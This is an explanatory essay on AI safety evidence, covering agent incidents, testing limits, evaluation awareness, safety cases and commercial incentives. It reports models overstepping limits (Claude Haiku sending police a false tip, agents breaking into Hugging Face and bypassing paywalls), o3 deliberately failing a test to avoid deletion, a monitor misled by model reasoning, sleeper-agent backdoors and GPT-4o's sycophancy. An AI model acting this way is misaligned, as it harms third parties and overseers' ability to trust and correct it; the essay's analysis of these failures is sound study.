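Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, includes an incident in which the model's task was only to use ordinary web pages. Such incidents are useful evidence because hacking tests tell a model to attack something, so they may be a poor guide to how it behaves in other work. The report also describes Claude models exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and getting around restrictions to reach data that required payment or a digital pass. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies.

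Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms. On 18 July, the model came to a page about an unsolved murder and sent the police a tip. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the site gave no description.

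The false homicide tip that Anthropic's model sent to the Philadelphia police was marked as spam, and nobody investigated it. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* reports that Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it. The police called the delay "unacceptable". *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports a separate case in which a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before the last step.

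Anthropic considers these cases much less serious than the break-ins and says they had minimal impact. That seems fair for the tip, given what happened to it. But in September the company had argued that the misbehaviour in its hacking incidents was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to attack anything. Nobody had told Haiku to attack anything either. The incident doesn't refute Anthropic's argument, because inventing a witness statement is not the same as breaking into a company. But it does show that tools let a model act on a hallucination, since an agent can send a made-up statement to the police, while a chatbot can only show it to a user, who may check it.

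### Detection and disclosure

| Incident | Earliest known action | Detection | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models at Hugging Face | 10 July | By 16 July (Hugging Face); 19 July (OpenAI) | 16 July (Hugging Face); 21 July (OpenAI) |
| Claude at three organisations | April | 24 July (Anthropic) | 30 July |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August (Anthropic) | 9 September |
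| Mythos 5 in the UK test | 25 July | 28 July (AISI) | 4 August |
| Claude Haiku 4.5's false tip | 18 July | By 7 October (Anthropic) | 9 October |

The companies usually disclosed an incident within weeks of finding it, but finding it could take months because nobody was looking. AISI detected its incident fastest, through general security monitoring that detected data leaving through an anonymity network. AISI had no system for watching the agents as they worked.

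Most of these accounts come from the organisations whose models or tests were at fault, which have a reason to play down what happened, as Anthropic did in its first explanation. Relying on these accounts also makes comparisons between companies unfair, because a developer that searches hundreds of millions of transcripts will find more incidents than one that searches none. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite incidents involving Google and Meta models, so the problem extends beyond the two companies that published most. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought in METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, published their own report on the Hugging Face incident in August.

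The number of incidents does not show how often models misbehave. Axios reported on 26 September that tens of thousands of episodes were under investigation. That many would be a serious problem in a million runs but rare in a billion, and the total could include both break-ins and trivial workarounds. Anthropic's first search found misbehaviour in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. This probably understates the danger, because the misbehaviour needed an open internet connection and, in most cases, a task that had stalled. AISI's figures come closer to a rate under those conditions. Mythos 5 acted against outsiders in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). Both figures come from a single challenge with the filters off, so they can't be applied to customers. But customers' agents will also get stuck, for example when a pharmacy's ordering system is down during a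 prescription renewal, and what they do next depends partly on whether they have learned to stop.

### Safeguards missing from internal use

Testers switch off safeguards because a filter that blocks every hacking attempt would prevent them from learning what the model could do without it. But a company may then run its most capable models with less protection than its customers get. Alan Chan and Sam Manning have also drawn attention to safeguards missing from internal use.

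OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, but not of the agents in the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. It later found that giving a model the instructions and software setup used in ChatGPT could make it more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tests. It also estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI had improved its monitor using what it learned from the incident. Anthropic likewise says that its security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. It generally checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

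A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can be misled by it. When Anthropic ran a new monitor of this kind on its July incidents, it missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Other monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught the behaviour.

Both companies slowed their work. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. It now requires monitoring of reasoning whenever models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or tests. It expects staff to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false. Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on 23 July and paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks, though most had resumed by the end of August. In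 October, after the Philadelphia case, it cut off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. By then the incidents had led to inquiries by the US Federal Trade Commission and the European Commission.

Some of the fixes are simple. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that a task can be solved before giving it to a model, and to say explicitly which systems are off limits. It also wants them to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If the test is misconfigured, the second sentence is false, and a model that discovers this has no instruction to stay offline.

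## How much can testing prove about a model?

Developers rely partly on tests to decide whether to release a model. Suppose the developer of the medical model asks it 3,000 questions about children's doses, and doctors judge every answer safe. The developer can conclude that dangerous doses are probably rare, but not that the model never gives one. A short calculation gives a limit on how common dangerous doses could still be.

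### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that the model gives a dangerous answer to any one question, and assume that the answers are independent. The chance of a safe answer is then 1 − p, and the chance of n safe answers in a row is (1 − p)^n. Nobody knows p, but we can rule out any value so high that a clean run would have been a surprising piece of luck. By convention, statisticians rule out values that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest value left satisfies

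(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 safe answers, the developer can be 95% confident that the model gives a dangerous answer less than once in 1,000 questions. Stronger claims need far more trials:

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials needed | Failures a day at that rate, with a billion conversations a day |
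|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 1 |

One dangerous answer during the test raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the developer would need about 4.7 million trials to rule out a rate of one in a million. A model can also pass by luck. If a developer tested 20 models that each failed on average once in 1,000 answers, about one of them would answer 3,000 questions without a failure. The bound is therefore weaker evidence if a company chooses which results to publish. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) criticises this practice.

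### Lessons from aircraft software

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system that must fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour missions. Such a system would run for about ten billion hours between failures. Testers would expect to wait more than a million years for a single copy to fail, or 114 years for the first failure among 10,000 copies.

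Butler and Finelli also considered a shortcut, in which programmers fix each bug they find and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes. But the last of those bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

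Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). If all we know about a system is that it has run for some period without failing, it has only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. A model with three million clean test conversations would have about an even chance of getting through the next three million without a failure, and at a billion conversations a day, those would take just over four minutes.

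Developers can test a language model faster by running thousands of conversations at once. Butler and Finelli accepted that quick tests can work for slow systems. They calculated that testers could check a system that handles one input a day to the same standard in about 1.3 years if each test took a tenth of a second. However, someone also has to decide whether each answer is right. If a doctor spent five minutes on each of three million answers, the checking would take 250,000 hours, or about 125 working years.

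The developer could have another language model grade the answers. If that grader detected only half of the dangerous ones, the bound would double from 3/n to 6/n, which is still useful. The greater worry is an error that the grader shares with the model and therefore never detects, because a test with no detected failures, however long, would be no evidence about that error.

### Why real use is harder

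The rule of three also assumes that the test questions are a random sample of the questions people will ask, which they seldom are. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points depending on the question format, so a multiple-choice test may be a poor guide to how a model replies to a worried parent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which researchers trained models to sound warmer. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores hardly changed.

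*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) analyses the general case, in which a model fails in conditions that are rare in tests but common in use. Suppose the medical model gets doses wrong only when a parent mixes two languages, and that such questions make up 10% of real use but 0.1% of the test. Three million test questions would include only 3,000 of them. If the model answered all 3,000 safely, the developer could be confident that it fails on fewer than one in 1,000 mixed-language questions, and so on fewer than one in 10,000 of all real questions. This bound is 100 times weaker than one in a million because mixed-language questions are 100 times more common in use than in the test. If the test included none, it would put no bound on how often the model fails on them.

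People trying to misuse a model choose their prompts deliberately, as GAO's covert tests illustrated. Researchers have got past safety training simply by putting harmful requests in the past tense. Developers therefore use red teams, groups who attack a model to find its weaknesses. But a red team may find no weaknesses only because it lacked time, access or the right idea.

Test results also go out of date. They apply to one version of a model with particular instructions and tools, and developers keep changing all of these. If a developer retrains the medical model to correct its advice on fevers, the training may also change its answers about doses. Earlier results are still some evidence about a similar model, but the developer can't simply add the old clean trials to the new ones.

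### Models that recognise tests

Unlike aircraft software, a language model might change its behaviour because it is being tested. Test conversations often look different from real ones, and a model can learn to respond to the difference. Researchers call the ability to tell them apart evaluation awareness. It can distort results in either direction, since a model may behave better because it is being tested or worse because it treats the people in a simulation as unreal. Both possibilities complicated the UK AI Security Institute's replays of the Mythos 5 attack.

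*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) is one of the most careful measurements of how well models can tell tests from real use. The researchers collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, covering both chats and agents' coding work, and had 12 models classify them. Each model answered up to five questions about a transcript, such as whether a subtly wrong response in it would cause anyone real harm. The researchers chose the combination of questions that worked best for each model from a list of 20.

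Each model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition would score 1. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family, with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reaching 0.87.

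A 2025 study by Joe Needham and colleagues tested nine models on 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and reported scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents. The two studies' figures do not measure a year's progress, because the transcripts and questions differed. Li and colleagues found that such choices matter a lot. Using questions chosen for another model could lower a score by up to 0.08, and every model, whichever company made it, judged transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 to be more like real use.

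Li and colleagues asked the models outright, so their scores are closer to an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. Testers can instead search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. Anthropic found that the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for a signal of this inside six openly available models. They compared each model's internal activity when it was told it was talking to a real user with its activity when it was told it was talking to an AI evaluator. The difference also helped to separate real chats from questions in an honesty test, with a score above 0.7 in every model at the network layer where it worked best. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers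 to the honesty questions gave no sign that it had recognised a test.

These models were much smaller than the leading ones, and the signal may partly reflect differences in subject and style between chats and test questions. But the result suggests that counting models' remarks about being tested can seriously understate evaluation awareness. The remarks are already a problem for testers. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

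Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on this is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank IAPS, describes a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research gave OpenAI's o3 a chemistry test with a hidden note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers and then deliberately failed. This shows that a model can fail on purpose when it has a reason to, but ordinary tests do not contain such a note. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites experiments by Knecht and colleagues in which a reasoning model's remarks about being tested made little difference to how it behaved. That is reassuring about cases where a model mentions the test, but if Heidari and colleagues are right, recognition could also affect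 behaviour when the model doesn't mention it.

A model could hide a fault without recognising tests perfectly. Suppose it misbehaved only in the conversations that looked most clearly real, and that these made up 10% of real use but 0.1% of tests. Three million tests would then include only about 3,000 such conversations, and passing every test would rule out only failure rates above about one in 10,000 in real use. Making tests look more like real use would help more than adding tests of the same kind.

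The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded in February that reliable testing before release had become harder, partly because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed until after release. It also concluded that developers cannot yet give "robust, quantifiable assurances" that a system will avoid particular harmful behaviours, although many older safety-critical industries must give such assurances. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported in December that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning.

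### Safety cases

Industries that cannot prove safety by testing alone combine test results with other evidence in a safety case. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965. The developer states a main claim, such as "this model is safe enough for parents asking about common painkillers", and divides it into smaller claims that evidence can support. In this example, they might be that a filter blocks any dose too high for the child's weight, that the model asks about liver disease, and that staff will notice and correct errors after release. The developer must also explain why the smaller claims together establish the main one.

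Combining evidence about a model and a separate safety filter can greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose the model gives 3,000 safe answers in a row about drug doses, and the filter, tested separately, catches all of 3,000 dangerous doses. Each probably fails less than once in 1,000 times. If their failures are independent, a dangerous dose will get past both less than about once in a million answers, and showing this takes 6,000 trials instead of three million. But this reduction depends entirely on the failures being independent. Butler and Finelli examined the same assumption for programs written separately to back each other up, and found that experiments could not justify it at the level of reliability required. The developer needs some other reason to assume independence, such as the filter being written in ordinary code.

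*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that safety cases for AI fall well short of practice in other industries. According to the paper, AI developers mostly argue that a system is safe to release because they have tested it and found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and crash-free test flights are only part of the evidence. A full safety case runs from the start of development until the system is retired. For a language model, it would cover decisions such as whether to remove weapons-related material from the training data, or whether to adopt a design that performs better but has less readable reasoning.

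Feakins and colleagues also criticise the arguments made in AI safety cases. One published outline for a safety case cites evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but does not explain why the evidence establishes the claim. Feakins and colleagues worry that safety cases could become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already made. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has objected to safety cases for AI, arguing that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a proper safety case is to collect evidence about risks throughout development.

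Their main criticism is persuasive, because a safety case based on finding no faults has all the weaknesses of the tests behind it. Copying aviation would help less than they suggest, though. An engineer can calculate how a thicker fan blade will change the stress on an engine, but developers of language models usually have to train a model and see what happens, as Kutasov and colleagues did when they compared sets of training examples. A record of careful decisions is weaker evidence when nobody could predict their effects.

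### What formal verification proves

Formal verification avoids the problem of testing only a sample of inputs. Engineers write a mathematical proof that a program meets a specification on every input the proof covers, and a simple program called a proof checker confirms each step. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives the example of CompCert, a program that translates C code into instructions for a processor. Yao (2026) writes in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* that the method has been too expensive for most commercial software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took experts 20 person-years.

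Language models are making such proofs much easier to produce. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project by Anthropic and a partner, Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases Claude had to fix bugs first, because no one can prove that faulty code is correct. One proof shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size. Testers could never show this by trying the inputs one at a time.

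These proofs are about the libraries, not Claude. Nobody has to trust Claude to accept them, because the proof checker would reject a faulty step whoever wrote it. For the same reason, a valid proof is no evidence that Claude will give a parent the right dose or stay within its instructions on the next task. The proofs also cover only the properties stated in them, so a library that never crashes with a memory error could still calculate the wrong dose.

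Formal verification is more useful for the software around a model than for the model itself, because nobody can write a complete specification of good medical advice. A developer could prove that a dose filter always enforces its limits. A developer could also use verification to remove flaws that agents might use to escape from a sandbox, as OpenAI's agents did before they attacked Hugging Face. Verification would not have prevented Anthropic's incidents, in which a misunderstanding left Claude connected to the internet.

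### What interpretability adds

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, argues that people need to look inside models because behaviour alone does not show whether a good score comes from the mechanism the developer wanted. Evan Hubinger and colleagues demonstrated the problem in 2024 with models they called sleeper agents. They trained one to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A tester whose prompts all gave the year as 2023 could run millions of tests without detecting it.

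So far, interpretability is most useful as a check on tests. Researchers can find a pattern of activity associated with being tested, suppress it, and see whether the model behaves worse. If it does, its original score was probably too good. Tim Hua and colleagues tried this in 2025 on a model they had trained to behave differently when it recognised a test. They made it behave during a test as it did with real users by adjusting its internal activity. In similar experiments on its own models, Anthropic found that weakening these patterns changes behaviour relevant to safety.

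These methods cannot yet establish that a model is safe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that they depend on major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them incorrectly. Suppressing one pattern may leave others that have the same effect, and strong adjustments can damage the model. When Heidari and colleagues adjusted one model too strongly, it returned empty answers. The check also requires access to the model's internal activity, which the makers of closed models rarely give to outsiders.

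## What do commercial incentives reward developers for saying about safety?

The developer of a medical model has seen its test results, its failures and any doubts its staff raised, but a hospital choosing between two such models sees mostly what their developers decided to publish. Economists have studied markets like this for more than fifty years. Their theories help predict when a seller will be honest, without assuming that anyone in the company is unusually good or bad.

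### The market for lemons

In 1970, George Akerlof explained how hidden quality can drive good products out of a market. His main example was used cars, some of which turn out to be "lemons", or duds.

Suppose a carefully tested medical model is worth $10 million a year to a hospital and costs $8 million to supply, while a carelessly tested one is worth $4 million and costs $2 million. If hospitals can't tell them apart and half the models on sale are careful, a model picked at random is worth $7 million on average, so no hospital will pay more than that. Careful developers would lose money at that price, so they leave. Hospitals then realise that only careless models remain, and will pay at most $4 million. If a share q of the models are careful, the average value in millions of dollars is

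10q + 4(1 − q) = 4 + 6q

so careful developers can cover their costs only if q is at least two-thirds.

A real AI company would find it easier to test less and keep selling than to leave the market. The example also assumes that hospitals never learn which models were carelessly developed. Economists call a used car an experience good because buyers usually learn its quality within months. A vitamin supplement is a credence good because buyers often can't judge its quality even after using it.

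Using a language model reveals only some of its qualities. A parent soon learns whether a medical model is quick and polite, but not whether it is safe. As the rule of three implies, a hospital could see thousands of safe answers from a model that is still too dangerous to use, and staff may not notice a wrong dose if the child recovers.

### When sellers reveal the truth anyway

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate 1981 papers that sellers may voluntarily reveal the quality of their products, even when it is poor. Suppose a laboratory has rated every medical model from 1 to 10, with equal numbers at each rating. A developer can publish its model's rating or stay silent, but it can't lie. If every developer stayed silent, buyers would assume an average rating of 5.5, so developers of models rated 6 or higher would publish. The remaining models would then average 3, which would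 give developers of models rated 4 or 5 a reason to publish too. This would continue until only developers of models rated 1 had nothing to gain from publishing, and buyers could assume that any unpublished rating was a 1.

Economists call this unravelling. In *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, Milgrom (2008) gives the example of a furnace salesman with a chart of one model's lifetime costs. A buyer who understood unravelling would ask what the salesman had left off the chart.

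The argument that customers can learn a great deal from what developers leave out requires claims that buyers can check, but nobody issues an agreed safety rating for language models. Developers choose many of their own tests, and a hospital can't easily tell whether a good result is typical or the best of several attempts.

Hummel, Morgan and Stocken proved in *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* (2017) that sellers may not disclose everything they know if buyers are unsure what information they have. Suppose half the developers in the example never had their models rated, and that these models are as good on average as the others. Silence may now mean only that a model has no rating. Developers whose models are rated 5 or higher will still publish, but those with ratings of 1 to 4 can hide among the unrated, and buyers will value a model with no published rating at about 4.6. A developer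 may also prefer not to test for a fault if a bad result could later come out in court.

Finally, buyers have to be suspicious when developers withhold information. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* with a simple game in which one player could reveal information to another. Players revealed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers were not suspicious enough unless they got repeated feedback. Hospitals get little feedback about rare dangers, so they may make the same mistake.

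### Pledges and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if it costs nothing to make and nobody can check it. Cheap talk is useful when both sides want the same thing, as when two people arrange where to meet. But a careless developer gains as much as a careful one from telling a hospital that safety comes first, so the hospital learns nothing from the claim.

A signal is more convincing if it would cost a careless developer more than a careful one. Suppose a developer would gain $5 million a year if people believed its safety claims, and could offer to pay $50 million for every child its model seriously harms. A careful developer that expects one such case in 100 years would pay an average of $500,000 a year. A careless one that expects a case every five years would pay an average of $10 million a year, so it would not make the offer.

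Withholding a product is a stronger signal than pledging to withhold a dangerous one, because the company loses sales immediately. A pledge costs nothing until a model crosses the pledge's danger threshold, and by then the company may have weakened the pledge. If a delay would cost $200 million, a model has a 10% chance of crossing the threshold, and the company then has a 50% chance of keeping its word, the expected cost of the pledge is only $10 million.

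The reason for a delay can still be unclear. A company may hold back a model because it is expensive to run or because secrecy attracts attention. OpenAI's pause in training after its agents attacked Hugging Face is better evidence of concern than a statement would be, but by then the attack was public and OpenAI had its reputation to repair.

### Reasons to understate danger, exaggerate it or reduce it

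Companies have commercial reasons to understate danger. A frank warning may put off customers, more testing may let a rival release first, and a written record of a fault may help someone who sues. Companies do sometimes present themselves too favourably, as Anthropic did in its first account of its models' break-ins, much of which it later withdrew. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) cites reports that Meta may have submitted a specially tuned model to a benchmark and released a different one. That case concerns how capable a model looked, but a company could do the same with a safety test.

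A company can also gain by exaggerating danger. Powerful technology attracts attention and investment, and strict rules may burden smaller rivals more. Hiscott mentions a cynical reading in which industry leaders stress the risks to present themselves as the only people able to manage them. The evidence for this motive is weak, because someone who sincerely believed in the danger might issue the same warnings.

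Commercial incentives also reward developers for making products safer. By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that after the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued in August, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations and introduced alerts for parents. The company also faced other pressures, but the admission shows that legal action can be followed by disclosure as well as secrecy.

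Business customers are likely to reward safety when failures would cost them money. A hospital has good reason to demand careful testing if parents could sue it over a wrong dose given to their child. A shop might instead prefer an assistant like the one Petrova and Burden tested, which sells a profitable supplement without mentioning the risks. There is little evidence on what business customers reward, and some will want a model to be safe for the business rather than for the public.

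All these rewards depend on whether customers, courts and journalists can tell real safety from its appearance. *Beware safety-washing*, an essay modelled on criticism of "greenwashing", warns that a company which gets public approval for looking safe has less reason to do the costly work. For example, it suggests a company might publicise its safety team without giving it much power.

### Drug trials

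Medicine has much better evidence on how a commercial interest affects research. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review of 75 papers, compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. A risk ratio of 1 would mean that sponsorship made no difference:

| Outcome | Risk ratio for sponsored studies | 95% confidence interval |
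|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |

If 50 of every 100 independent studies found a product effective, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. Only four papers covered harms, so the interval for harms is too wide to be informative. This limits the comparison with AI safety, where the main question is about harms. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for effectiveness and low for conclusions.

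By the usual standards, sponsored studies were about as likely as others to have used sound methods, and they were better at blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who got which treatment. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists less visible ways for a sponsor to influence a study, including how it frames the question, what it leaves out of its report and how it words the conclusions. For instance, a company could run a flawless trial that compares its painkiller with too low a dose of a rival's. Some of the difference in results may also be innocent, if companies mostly pay for large trials of drugs that already look promising.

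Like the sponsor of a drug study, an AI developer could report its results accurately and still draw too broad a conclusion. It could test its medical model only on simple questions, for example, and conclude that the model is safe for parents to use. Checking the arithmetic would not reveal the problem. The low agreement between results and conclusions in sponsored drug studies is a reason to read a developer's test data separately from its summary.

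The Cochrane ratios can't be applied directly to AI because the drug and AI industries differ in ways that have opposing effects. A drug company needs a regulator's approval before it can sell a new medicine, while AI developers have mostly decided for themselves when a model was ready. But outsiders can test a chatbot far more cheaply than a drug. Petrova and Burden, for example, needed only access to the models and some invented customers.

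### The comparison with tobacco

Hiscott compares AI companies with the tobacco industry, which spent decades producing research to cast doubt on the harms of smoking. S. J. Green, who ran research at British American Tobacco while the company was concealing evidence, later wrote that demanding scientific proof was "always a formula for inaction and delay". Hiscott worries that AI companies, which have become more secretive about their research since 2020, could use gaps in the evidence in the same way.

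Industry money also reaches universities. Hiscott cites a 2020 study of a few prestigious universities, in which 88% of AI faculty and 97% of those in ethics had at some time received funding from large technology companies or worked for them. Readers therefore have reason to check who funded academic studies too, though a past grant doesn't show that anyone slanted a particular result.

The comparison with tobacco companies fails in important respects. Tobacco companies denied a danger they knew about, whereas leading AI companies often discuss the dangers of their products publicly. Anthropic, for instance, published its own findings on blackmail by Claude and reported break-ins that the victims had not noticed. AI developers also often don't know how dangerous a product is. Failure to investigate may therefore be a bigger problem than concealment, and it leaves no incriminating documents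 for a court to find.

### What company researchers study

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, looked for what companies fail to study. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five large AI companies and six American universities, written between January 2020 and March 2025, and classed 1,178 as research on safety or reliability. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing models before release. They gave less attention to bias and to what happens once people use the products.

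The researchers then searched titles and abstracts for high-risk subjects, including medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. 4% of the companies' papers covered any of these, compared with 6% of the universities'. None of the papers they found on how AI influences people's behaviour dealt with addiction or users forming relationships with chatbots. Strauss and colleagues argue that the companies hold the best data on such harms and have financial reasons not to publicise them.

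The gap between 4% and 6% is too small to support that argument by itself, since universities mostly neglected these subjects too. Companies also devoted a larger share of their papers to safety and reliability, 16% compared with 12% for universities. But relative to their total output, companies published about twice as much as universities on hallucinations and other factual errors, and only about a third as much on misinformation. A customer who notices a chatbot's error may cancel a subscription, while misinformation often harms people who never bought the product. One would expect this pattern if companies studied the faults that cost them sales, but it doesn't prove that motive.

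The search also identified medical papers crudely, by words such as "hospital" or "clinician", so it would have missed a paper about parents asking a chatbot for doses. It covered only published work, and the period it covered ended shortly before OpenAI published HealthBench, a test of health advice.

OpenAI had also begun to study emotional attachment with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in late 2024. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused these outcomes, since lonely people may use chatbots more. Still, the finding was awkward for a company that treated frequent use as a sign of success.

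### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users talked to at the time. The update made it sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them when it shouldn't. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

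Changing the weights given to quality and user approval can reverse which reply training favours. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.9 for quality and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If quality counts for 80% of the reward and approval for the rest, the honest reply wins by 0.82 to 0.66. If quality counts for only 40%, the flattering reply wins by 0.78 to 0.66.

OpenAI tried a few candidate versions of ChatGPT on a small number of users. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred one known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to praise people and keep them talking. OpenAI released HH to everyone on 25 April despite the team's concern.

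The fault was soon obvious. When someone mockingly proposed a café selling soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the Sunday night and began restoring an earlier version on the Monday, three days after the release. It said at first that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. On 2 May it published the longer explanation, in which it described the decision to launch as "the wrong call".

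The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that some testers felt the model was slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. Three employees told the Times that the tone team had set up a discussion channel about sycophancy before the launch. OpenAI and the employees may have been describing different parts of the review, but OpenAI's version makes the mistake look more excusable.

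In either account, OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although sycophancy was against its own published guidelines for models. Anthropic had built such a test in 2022. OpenAI's safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. An outsider could not have known whether OpenAI was hiding a bad score or had never measured one. That uncertainty stops unravelling, because outsiders can't treat a company's silence as a sign of a bad score. User approval had influenced both the model's training and the decision to launch it, so the same bias affected the model and the test it had to pass.

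The quick reversal suggests that companies will act to protect their reputation when customers can see a fault. This pressure worked less well for subtler faults. OpenAI went back to a version from March that its chief executive, Sam Altman, also described as too sycophantic, because an older one would have been worse at mathematics and coding. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, over a longer period than the few days the withdrawn version was in use. Nine went to hospital and three died. Such cases can't show how often ChatGPT caused a crisis, but satisfaction scores would miss these harms, since a user may be delighted with a chatbot that confirms a delusion.

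### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when user trials looked good. It also said it would explain known limitations of smaller updates. In August, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) reported that the new model gave sycophantic replies to less than 6% of prompts designed to provoke them, down from 14.5%. OpenAI acknowledged that reducing sycophancy can make users less satisfied.

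OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5, but brought it back after little more than a day of protests from users. It also said it would make GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier", as Tangermann reports in *OpenAI Announces That It’s Making GPT-5 More Sycophantic After User Backlash*. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and circulated a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In January, when only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT the next month.

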